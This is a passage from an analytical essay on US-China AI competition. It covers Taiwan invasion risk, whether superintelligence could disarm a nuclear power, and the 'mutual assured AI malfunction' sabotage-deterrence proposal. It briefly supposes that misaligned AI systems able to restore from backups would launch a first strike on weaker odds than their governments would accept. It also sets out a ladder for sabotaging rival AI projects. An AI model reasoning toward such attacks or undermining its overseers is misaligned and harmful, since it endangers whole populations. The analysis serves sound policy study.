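US intelligence agencies rejected that reading in March 2026. In their assessment, Beijing has set no date for unification and is not planning an invasion for 2027 (Liang 2026, *U.S. Intelligence*). They also believe Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be extremely difficult and carry a high risk of failure.

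The Pentagon's latest annual report, from December 2025, sounds more alarming because it covers what China will be able to do. In the passage reproduced by Small Wars Journal, it concludes that Beijing expects its forces to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The report covers events only up to early 2025. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, finds both disruption and progress in it.

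Analysts disagree about how ready China is. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, identify serious weaknesses in hunting submarines, coordinating the branches of its armed forces, and command, which officers share with political commissars. Shugart (2026), in *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, warns against complacency. China has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious vehicles, developed equipment for unloading forces without a port, and rapidly expanded its missile forces.

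Both arguments could be right, because a badly led force can have good equipment. Jones and colleagues also describe corruption, including falsified training certificates and proficiency reports. A Chinese leader who wanted military options in late 2027 might hear that the forces had met their goal and have no good way to check.

### The Taiwan Strait in late 2026

Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November 2026, the most in any month of the year so far but 27 percent fewer than in November 2025. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) also lists six coast guard incursions that month, which brought the year's total to 72. Two of the six were law-enforcement patrols in the waters east of Taiwan, where a quarantine would also have to operate.

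A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that in early November China had massed more than 100 vessels in the region without announcing an exercise, and that it appeared to be rehearsing a blockade and wider operations in the Pacific (AsiaOne, *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say*, 2026). In *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, Yang (2026) thinks the activity was more likely several overlapping operations than one coordinated exercise. Either way, China can put enough ships to sea for a blockade without giving public notice.

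Other events suggest that an early war is less likely. In a major speech on November 12, Xi urged peaceful unification and did not mention force. In October the Communist Party formally expelled 16 senior officers, and *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M'Ba and Ho, 2026) notes concern about the turmoil's effect on military readiness. Taiwan's ruling party, which Beijing regards as separatist, made large gains in local elections on November 28 but failed to unseat opposition mayors in key cities, according to *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026* (Ha, 2026). Taiwan detected no Chinese military aircraft on election day.

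### Would an AI race leave time for an invasion?

Analysts seldom treat AI as the cause of a war over Taiwan. In CSIS's games, the blockade begins because of a long-held plan, pressure within China or a provocation by Taiwan. US intelligence agencies expect Beijing to consider its forces' readiness, Taiwanese politics and the chance of American intervention. Of the studies described here, AI plays a large part in the decision only in the 2032 scenario, where the generals fear falling behind over decades.

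These analysts and the AGI forecasters disagree mainly about how soon AI will transform armed forces. Boyd and colleagues assumed that the armed forces of 2037 would strongly resemble those of 2027, whereas AI 2027 has superintelligence designing new weapons during 2028. If the forecasters are right about the technology, the analysts have probably underrated AI as a motive for a blockade or invasion, but they may still be right about how long an invasion force takes to prepare.

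China would have to gather ships, troops, fuel and ammunition near the coast. In the 2032 scenario, it hides some of this buildup in annual exercises over the previous two years. Russia needed no fleet to invade Ukraine in 2022, but it still massed troops for months in view of commercial satellites. If Chinese leaders in AI 2027 ordered an invasion in June 2027 and needed four months to prepare, OpenBrain's research multiplier would be 10 when they gave the order and at least 50 when the troops sailed.

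An invasion therefore fits a fast AI race only if China has already begun preparing for other reasons, as it has in both "Arms race" and AI 2027's slowdown ending.

Preparing for an invasion might also be more useful to China than landing troops. A visible build-up could persuade Washington that an attack was really possible, which would strengthen China's bargaining position in treaty talks. But it would also give the United States months to reinforce the region and fly out chips.

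A quarantine or blockade could start much sooner, using ships China already keeps at sea. But if a blockade began in the story's August 2027, it might not shut down Taiwan's factories until October, and OpenBrain's multiplier would have doubled by then.

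## Whether superintelligence could quickly defeat a nuclear power

China has about 600 nuclear warheads. If these would still deter a United States that had superintelligence, Chinese leaders could lose the AI race and stay in power, so they would have little reason to risk a war over Taiwan or data centers. The scenarios in which they consider such a war assume that superintelligence could soon make the warheads useless.

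### The claim that a few months could be decisive

The best-known argument that superintelligence could quickly defeat a nuclear power comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with superintelligence would have the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers, who could do decades of military research in a few years. His comparison is the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power.

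He is more cautious about shorter leads. He calls it "plausible" that "mere months" would be enough if AI improved itself very quickly, because the leading side might then have far superhuman systems while its rival's systems were only about as capable as people. The leading side might not need a new army, since it could shut down the rival's forces by hacking, threaten the rival's leaders with small drone swarms, or develop new biological weapons.

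Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War shows only what a long technological lead does to a conventional army. Turning a two-month lead in AI into a 25-year lead in weapons would require weapons research to run at 150 times its normal speed. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier passes that figure by December 2027, but it measures the speedup in algorithmic research, which is done on computers. Weapons research also requires physical tests, such as trying out a new submarine detector at sea.

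RAND's Jim Mitre presented a more guarded version of this claim to the US Senate in March 2025, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* warns that AGI might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", shift the global balance of power, help amateurs build weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent, or make the world less stable while countries race to build it. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot hack back. Such an attack would achieve much less than disarming a nuclear power, because the victim would still have its missiles. Mitre adds that adopting a new technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first, which is a reason to doubt that a lead of a few months would decide much.

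Zweibelson (2026) goes further in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Marine Corps University Press, and treats AGI as a weapon that exceeds even nuclear ones. In the opening story, American AGI has built defenses against any incoming missile by 2030. When it then takes control of all American defense systems, China's AGI attacks within 12 hours.

James Fearon rejects the claim that superintelligence could quickly defeat a nuclear power in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks wonder weapons and a sudden shift in the balance of power are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to deter a rival with AGI too, unless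 the rival can destroy them before launch or stop them afterwards.

In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discuss three ways AI might quickly defeat a nuclear power: disabling its command network, finding its weapons, and improving missile defense. Aschenbrenner adds a fourth, building drones and robots in enormous numbers.

### Hacking the command network

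A nuclear force relies on radars, satellites, headquarters and radio links to detect an attack and pass on the order to retaliate. An AI that broke into this network might block the order or take control of the weapons. In AISI's tests, current models took over simulated company networks that no security staff were defending. Nuclear states, by contrast, guard their command networks and keep much of the equipment disconnected from outside networks.

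Getting in is therefore the first difficulty, and the second is that the damage wouldn't last. Fearon points out that an attacker who disabled the command network would still have to destroy the weapons, or overthrow the government, before anyone restored contact. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay more sympathetic to the decisive-advantage claim, similarly suggests that killing leaders and cutting communications might delay retaliation by minutes or hours, which would help only if the attacker were already close to finding every weapon.

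The defender has several fairly cheap countermeasures. It can disconnect more equipment, protect radio messages with printed tables of random codes, and program missiles to need no contact after launch. It can also give commanders their orders in advance, as Britain does by placing a sealed letter from the prime minister on each missile submarine for the crew to open if the government has been destroyed. These measures make retaliation harder to prevent, but they also give a frightened or mistaken crew more power to start a war.

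Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the network, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be the biggest worry in that case. According to the online essay, superhuman persuasion would probably work well on an unassisted person and less well on a leader with a trustworthy AI adviser. A nuclear state without good AI of its own would be more exposed.

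### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

An attacker knows where missile silos are, but would have to find the hidden submarines and truck-mounted missiles, all at about the same time.

Surprise would make a counterforce strike easier. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that an attack would be most feasible in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines are at sea. Submarines at sea have not always been safe either. According to pimpale, the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s.

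Today's non-acoustic sensors for finding submarines have short ranges. Lasers can detect objects down to about 200 meters underwater, and some people expect that to reach 500, according to the *Non-acoustic Sub Detection Primer*. Magnetic detectors have to fly low over the water or work below the surface. Hackaday's *Hunting Submarines Via Gravity Is A Tough Errand* (2026) reports that gravity sensors would need to be 10,000 to 100,000 times more sensitive to detect a submarine a kilometer away. AI can combine faint signals from many sensors, but it can't recover a signal that none of them recorded, so someone would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

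Stefanick (2025) expects protection for missile submarines to improve faster than the threats to them, because a navy can use much of the same technology to guard its own fleet. Stefanick concludes that the submarines will probably remain reliable for at least 20 years. But AI could compress 20 years of research into far fewer, so they could become vulnerable sooner. The argument that protection will improve faster than the threats would still apply if both sides had similar AI.

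To destroy every submarine, an attacker also has to track them all continuously, or at least have very recent sightings of them. Suppose the attacker locates one precisely and then loses contact while it moves at 10 knots, or 18.5 kilometers an hour. After one hour it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,100 square kilometers, and after six hours the circle covers nearly 39,000. If we assume for this example that a warhead could sink any submarine within 5 kilometers, the attacker would need at least 14 warheads after one hour and almost 500 after six. Using 500 warheads on one submarine would use up most of China's arsenal.

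Defenders can send more submarines to sea, put launchers on the road and build decoys and tunnels. Fearon passes on a suggestion to put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies can't follow. Decoys and tunnels are cheap compared with a worldwide sensor network, but more submarines are not. Moving launchers out of their garrisons can also look like preparation for an attack.

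### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with good missile defenses could afford to miss a few launchers. Pimpale considers this what makes a disarming strike viable at all.

American missile defenses are far too small today to stop a nuclear power's missiles. By pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired four at every incoming missile, it could engage 11. If the interceptors failed independently, it would have a 96 percent chance of stopping each missile and about a 63 percent chance of stopping all 11. Decoys would lower these odds.

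AI might make interceptors much cheaper. Pimpale imagines thousands on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. The orbiting interceptors would circle the whole planet, so only a few would be within reach of any launch site at a given moment. The online essay estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, and many more for a missile that accelerates faster. If both figures are right, 100,000 interceptors could destroy about 60 Hwasong-18s launched together from the same area. China or Russia could launch more than that, but perhaps not after a successful first strike against them.

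Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, 99 percent of which Israel and its allies intercepted. That rate is excellent against conventional explosives, but if the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through.

A country can also get around missile defenses by using decoys or missiles that change course unpredictably, or by delivering the bomb some other way. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defenses. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Superintelligence might make smugglers much easier to catch, but a country attacking a nuclear power would need to be sure it had caught all of them.

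Construction takes time too. The Trump administration estimates that its Golden Dome missile shield will take three years to build, which the online essay calls generous. During that time, a rival could build more warheads or sabotage the shield.

### Building drones and robots in time

Aschenbrenner imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones slipping into a country, locating its nuclear forces and sabotaging them, while robot factories produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Mass production could relieve the shortages of sensors and interceptors that limit the other methods. The AI 2027 endings assume a robot build-up on this scale.

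Small drones can already reach important targets. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them to damage bombers parked in the open at military airfields. Hitting a missile in a closed silo or a submarine under the Arctic ice is much harder. Tiny drones also carry little explosive and have small batteries, so billions of them might find a launcher but be unable to disable it.

The main bottleneck is the time it takes to turn a design into a working force. AI might design a better drone in an afternoon, but someone must still obtain materials, build the machines that make the drone, correct faults and teach the armed forces to use it. Fearon expects delays from thousands of small decisions, including disputes between organisations that no amount of intelligence can settle. Robots could remove some of these delays, but building them also requires factories.

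A build-up this large would be hard to hide, and the defender could respond with barriers, sensors and drones of its own. Guarding a few hundred launchers should take far fewer drones than searching a continent. That advantage would shrink if the attacker's factories doubled their output every few months and the defender's did not.

### The odds of a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to destroy nearly every launcher at once. If a country has *n* launchers and the attacker destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is *pⁿ* and the expected number of survivors is *n* × (1 − *p*). With 100 launchers and a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, and on average one launcher survives.

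The table also gives the result if missile defenses stop 90 percent of the surviving missiles. The figures are based on one missile with one warhead per launcher, although many launchers carry more.

| Chance of destroying each of 100 launchers | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no warhead gets through the defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 90% |
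| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 99% |

The last column supports pimpale's emphasis on missile defense. A mediocre strike combined with good defenses does better than a very good strike alone. But even the 90 percent result leaves a one in ten chance of losing a city, or perhaps several cities if the missile carries more than one warhead.

Launchers' chances of survival are also not independent, because they may share weaknesses such as a common command network, software or type of submarine engine. Suppose the attacker also has an 80 percent chance of disabling a common command network long enough to stop any surviving launcher from firing. The chance of avoiding retaliation then rises from 37 percent to 87 percent, because the attacker succeeds if it either cuts the network or destroys every launcher. In the extreme case, a single flaw gives the attacker a 99 percent chance of disabling all 100 launchers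 and a 1 percent chance of disabling none, even though the expected number of survivors is still one. A defender can reduce this danger by giving its submarines, trucks and bombers different equipment and separate ways to receive orders.

Attackers also have weaknesses that can affect many strikes at once. If they rely on one satellite network to find mobile launchers and that network fails, dozens of launchers may survive.

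The attacker would not know any of these probabilities. It would need about 300 realistic tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its weapons work at least 99 percent of the time. Those tests would not reveal problems that appear only when all the weapons attack together, and nobody can rehearse against a rival's real submarines and command network. Simulations depend on assumptions about the enemy that may be wrong. This is perhaps Fearon's best argument, because greater intelligence does not supply information about an event that has never happened.

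How much certainty an attacker needs depends on what it values. A democratic government would probably demand near-certainty before risking its cities. One reader of the online essay noted that an AI able to restore itself from backups might accept 99 percent destruction on its own side if the enemy were completely destroyed. Misaligned systems like those in AI 2027 could therefore be willing to attack with a much smaller advantage than their governments would require.

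### How long a lead would have to last

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build a disarming capability after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The estimate is for the mid-2030s and does not assume superintelligence, so a superintelligent project might be faster. But AI 2027 gives OpenBrain a lead of only two or three months. To finish a two-year build-up in that time, the United States would have to work about ten times as fast as Pimpale expects. Otherwise China would reach the same level of AI long before the weapons were ready and could use it to improve its own defenses.

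The lead could grow during the build-up. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that a project with automated AI research could turn a small lead into a large one, then use it to interfere with rivals' AI development. In that case China might never catch up. But on Dean's figures, even the American hacking of December 2027 would delay China by only about three weeks. To gain the extra years, the leader would need to get much better at sabotage or use force.

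The online essay falls between Aschenbrenner's and Fearon's positions. It concludes that the United States probably couldn't overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its position would weaken over time. Smaller nuclear states would be even easier to disarm or coerce. On this view, nuclear weapons only delay defeat for a country that can't develop AI in the meantime.

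A nuclear power might lose without a nuclear strike if a much richer and better-armed rival demanded one concession after another, none of them important enough to justify nuclear war. Fearon would reply that the weaker state can still raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it considers vital, and that the stronger state can't be sure what that includes. Either way, this kind of defeat would probably take years.

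The evidence therefore supports Fearon's view of a quick disarming strike against China if the American lead is only a few months. His view is less clearly right for a lead of several years, or for a country with no advanced AI. His countermeasures also have to be in place before the attack, and China may not see the need for them until late.

### Speed and error in military AI today

Armed forces already use AI to find and choose targets, though nothing they have is close to superintelligence. The American system Maven identifies possible targets, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage afterwards, according to Defense One (2026). Faster targeting has not eliminated basic mistakes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note that one of the targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project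 Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. Such errors would be serious in a disarming strike, because a wrong location can leave a nuclear launcher untouched.

Another error brought American forces close to a confrontation with China. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report. American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo,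 so they cancelled the operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said that the report "almost started a war". The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was carrying, and that the regional US command did not immediately comment. A boarding would have been a serious provocation, but China might well have responded with protests rather than force. The incident shows that a false AI-assisted report can get through several levels of a military organisation and that people can still catch it in time. It does not show how often a more capable AI would make such mistakes, or whether such an AI could defeat China's nuclear forces.

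Crisis simulations raise a different concern, that AI advisers might recommend escalation. SOFX's *Why the Military Can't Trust Generative AI* describes a report in which language models proposed aggressive moves, including nuclear ones, during simulated war games. In NSI's Taiwan game, however, the AI council was more cautious than the human one. The choice of model, its instructions and the rules of the game can affect the result. These games might help a government decide whether to trust a particular model's advice, but they don't test whether a model could find an enemy's submarines.

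When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft detected the test by collecting radioactive particles from the air. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with AI, where intelligence agencies may not recognise that a rival is close to superintelligence. They could also wrongly conclude that it is. For example, a Chinese analyst might report that American AI had learned to track China's submarines, and others in Beijing might be unable to disprove it.

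Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Miles Brundage, also in that collection, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will attack. In such a crisis, Chinese leaders could order an attack on American data centers to stop superintelligence from disabling their nuclear weapons, even if it could not have done so.

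## Mutual assured AI malfunction: the proposal to deter by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that fear of a rival's superintelligence could keep the peace instead of starting a war. If each government expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence, it has much less reason to try. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

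Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published their strategy in March 2025, a month before AI 2027 appeared. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies.

### The argument

The argument starts from two dangers that any government faces when a rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could keep control of its AI and develop weapons that no other country can resist, perhaps including ways around nuclear deterrence, or it could lose control of an AI that then endangers everyone. Either danger gives the government reason to stop the project, even if it can't tell which would happen.

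Let *q* be the chance that the rival loses control, *L* the harm a runaway AI would do to the threatened country, and *D* the harm a dominant rival would do. The expected harm is *q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × *D*. If the rival is an American project, *L* and *D* are both enormous for China, so the expected harm is enormous almost regardless of *q*. *D* is smaller for an American ally such as Britain, so its attitude toward the project depends mostly on *q*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think even allies would be gravely worried, because AI systems would be designing their successors with very little human supervision.

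Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the danger to arise quickly, through an "intelligence recursion" in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. In the Lawfare podcast *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks gave the example of a company with 200 researchers that might suddenly have 100,000 first-rate AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed. Together they would supply the labor of ten million people, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow their research, as it does at OpenBrain in AI 2027.

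The other main premise is that AI projects are easy to sabotage. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, large data centers are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. In the podcast, Hendrycks said that one unknown flaw in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would let Chinese spies see nearly everything at the leading American companies. Many of the top researchers are also Chinese citizens, whom Beijing could pressure through their families. A company could protect itself against these threats only by spending time and money that it would rather spend on research. OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 suggest that such protection does slow research.

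Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no state will dare to race openly for superintelligence, because rivals will sabotage its bid or threaten to. When Hendrycks (2025) announced the paper in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, its summary warned of states "preventively" sabotaging competing projects. In the April version, states "may threaten to sabotage" such projects. The later wording fits deterrence better because it makes the attack conditional. Hendrycks and colleagues add that they are not advocating attacks.

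The idea of bombing data centers predates MAIM. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called in 2023 for an international halt to frontier AI development, with participating countries willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Yudkowsky wanted a treaty first, with force to uphold it, whereas MAIM starts with threats in the hope that they will make agreements possible later.

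### A description of the world or a plan for it

The paper claims that MAIM is the default, and that states are already approaching it whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. It also claims that governments can make MAIM stable with the right measures, which requires different evidence.

Some of the evidence for MAIM as the default is good. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, intelligence agencies and military hackers need little reason to spy on a rival's AI companies or prepare attacks on them. But this shows only that AI projects are vulnerable to spying and sabotage. Deterrence also requires leaders to believe that superintelligence is near, that it would be decisive, and that their rivals would attack to prevent it.

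There is little sign that either government believes this. In the podcast, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world "might be at later" rather than what Chinese officials were discussing then. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND also sees neither government thinking this way so far. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. So the claim that MAIM is the default is a forecast of how governments will behave once they take superintelligence seriously.

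Even if the forecast is right, the default may not be peaceful. Hendrycks and Khoja call it "unstructured preemption", which sounds more like several frightened governments attacking whenever they judge it necessary than like a standoff. Their policy measures are supposed to turn this into deterrence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* summarises the position that a deterrence regime emerges naturally but requires maintenance.

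One reader of Hendrycks's announcement liked the paper overall but complained that it repeatedly presented what its authors wanted as inevitable. The complaint matters because governments may act on a prediction of sabotage. A defense ministry that considers sabotage inevitable will prepare for it, and its rivals will notice the preparations.

### From spying to missile strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues set out an escalation ladder for a state trying to stop a rival's AI project:

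1. Spies find out what the rival is building and which systems would be worth attacking.
2. Hackers or insiders covertly corrupt training data or model weights, so that an expensive training run produces a disappointing model.
3. Hackers openly disrupt a data center, for example by disabling its cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Armed forces launch kinetic strikes on data centers.
5. The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes a wider conflict.

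MAIM's proponents hope that states will stay on the lower steps of the escalation ladder. Hendrycks called kinetic strikes "pretty needless" in the podcast, since an attacker could disable the power plant instead. Whether states show that restraint depends on how long hackers can keep a project from recovering. A state that could gain only about three weeks by hacking, as in Dean's forecast, would soon consider missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, MAIM would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

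The ladder is also a way to communicate, because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to apply gradually stronger measures so that a rival can see their growing discomfort and change course. Open cyberattacks can send that signal, but covert sabotage can't send it nearly as well. Training runs often fail for innocent reasons, which gives saboteurs cover, but a company that blames its own software for a failed run has received no warning. In response to a related worry, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the victim doesn't need to know who attacked it, because a general risk of sabotage can deter by itself. Even then, the victim has to suspect that it was attacked.

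### Measures to make the threats safer

Several of the paper's proposals come from the Cold War, when the superpowers gradually learned that nuclear deterrence needed upkeep.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states declare their escalation ladders in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. If a power plant beside an American data center suddenly shut down, officials in Washington might think China was preparing to invade Taiwan. They would be less likely to think so if Beijing had said beforehand that it would respond to an intelligence recursion in this way.

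*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building large data centers far from cities. This would spare civilians if somebody bombed one, and it would make the threat to attack more believable, since a government might hesitate to black out a city. During the Cold War, strategists proposed aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities for a similar reason. Companies have not chosen their sites this way, and Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis.

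Transparency is meant to prevent attacks on harmless projects. The same chips can run a customer-service chatbot or thousands of AI researchers, and satellite images don't show which. If rivals could inspect one another's data centers, they would not have to assume the worst about every new building. Hendrycks compares this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War enemies let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. Inspectors might learn valuable secrets, so the authors suggest that an AI could examine the code and report only whether the project complies with the rules. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting AI, which is hard to arrange between rivals who suspect each other of sabotage.

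Another proposal is for states to get better at hacking each other's data centers. A government without a good cyberattack might have to choose between bombing a data center and doing nothing, so the proposal could be less provocative than it sounds.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also cautions against very strong defenses. It recommends that companies secure their laboratories against terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, roughly security level 3 or 4, and put much less emphasis on level 5, which would keep out a superpower. A project that no rival could see into or disrupt would remove the threat on which MAIM depends. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted missile defenses in 1972 partly because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first. In AI 2027, by contrast, both companies pursue very strong defenses.

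### The case against an American Manhattan Project

Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In an essay that same year, Aschenbrenner also expected a government project. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote partly to argue against this plan, which they call the monopoly strategy. They also reject a hands-off approach and a voluntary moratorium. They call their own strategy multipolar because several powers would hold one another in check.

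Their main objection is that rivals would try to prevent an American monopoly. The original Manhattan Project built its bomb at remote sites that Germany and Japan could not practically attack. A modern version would need enormous data centers, which satellites would find, and Hendrycks adds that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. Once China knew that the goal was power over every other country, it would have an unusually strong reason to attack.

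Such a project might also slow American research. Many of the best researchers at American companies come from rival countries or have family there, and others would not get a security clearance. The project would lose much of its talent if it removed these researchers, and would be open to spies if it kept them. Hendrycks also thought in March 2025 that the American lead over China had shrunk too far for the plan to be robust.

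The objection to a Manhattan Project also applies to private companies if they get close enough to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja treat an intelligence recursion as the activity most worth deterring, and distinguish it from today's research, in which people still use AI as an assistant. They say most of the leading companies are planning for one. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, an American company could soon start one without any government program, and Beijing would have to decide whether it mattered that the company was separate from Washington.

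### Nonproliferation and competitiveness

Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. It can work on governments, which have something to lose and known locations that can be attacked, but it works badly on terrorists, so the nonproliferation part is meant to keep dangerous AI away from them. States would track advanced chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, protect model weights from theft, and require AI companies to block dangerous requests, as DNA suppliers screen orders for parts of deadly viruses.

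Hendrycks expects China and the United States to cooperate on this because a terrorist with a new virus would threaten both. Tracking the chips' locations would also support deterrence, because a government could then tell where a rival might be attempting a recursion.

Under the competitiveness part of the proposal, states may still race to build better drones and robots, use AI throughout their armed forces, and make more of their own chips. Hendrycks noted in the podcast that many forecasters put the chance of China invading Taiwan this decade at 20 percent or more, and he called the loss of Taiwan's chip factories a "clear loss condition" for the United States. A country with its own factories would have less to fear from such a war. But it would also have more chips available for a recursion, so this competition conflicts with deterrence unless inspectors can see how companies use the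 chips.

Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect the standoff to last forever, but they hope it will hold for some years, until states can replace espionage and threats with verified agreements. Several governments might then supervise a slow recursion together and share the benefits.

### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks has said he chose the name MAIM largely to allude to mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked. MAIM differs from MAD in almost every important respect.

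| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Act the threat is meant to prevent | A nuclear attack | A bid for superintelligence, especially through a recursion |
| What the threat would destroy | Cities and much of the population | An AI project, or part of one |
| When a state would carry it out | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Whether the victim could retaliate | Yes, with nuclear forces that survived | Probably, by sabotage or ordinary military force, but MAIM does not depend on it |
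| How visible the forbidden act is | Very visible, usually within minutes | Buildings are visible, but the research inside them is not |

Under MAD, each side's cities are exposed and its weapons are protected. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts this logic, because Cold War stability came from neither side being able to strike first without suffering retaliation. MAIM instead requires the threatened AI project to stay vulnerable to a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structure is different, describing MAIM as preemption and comparing it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear program. In the terms used earlier, these would be preventive attacks.

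The smaller scale of destruction makes the threat easier to believe but less frightening. An American president might not sacrifice New York to avenge a lost ally, but a Chinese leader could plausibly order hackers to shut down a power plant. Suppose a government values superintelligence at *G*, would lose *C* if rivals wrecked its project, and thinks they would succeed with probability *p*. It expects to gain from racing if *p* is less than *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*). If *G* is ten times *C*, rivals need about a 91 percent chance of stopping the project to deter it. If *C* is ten times *G*, as it might be for a nuclear attack, a chance of just over 9 percent is enough.

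These figures are based on a single act of sabotage. But the government could repair the damage and try again, so its rivals might have to keep attacking for years. Fear that sabotage would lead to nuclear war would raise *C* and make racing less attractive, but it would also make rivals more reluctant to attack.

The difference in visibility may matter just as much. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line among the things that make MAD work. Everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but a recursion might begin when a manager lets AI systems choose the next experiments without asking anyone, and nothing outside the building would change.

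MAIM also gives more countries a say in which AI projects are too dangerous. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* includes Vladimir Putin among the leaders who might threaten sabotage, although Russia has little chance of building superintelligence first. Even if the United States and China agreed on what counted as a dangerous project, Russia could disagree.

### Why sabotage does not deter anyone in AI 2027

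AI 2027 contains most of the steps on the MAIM ladder, from spying to plans for kinetic strikes, yet neither company stops racing.

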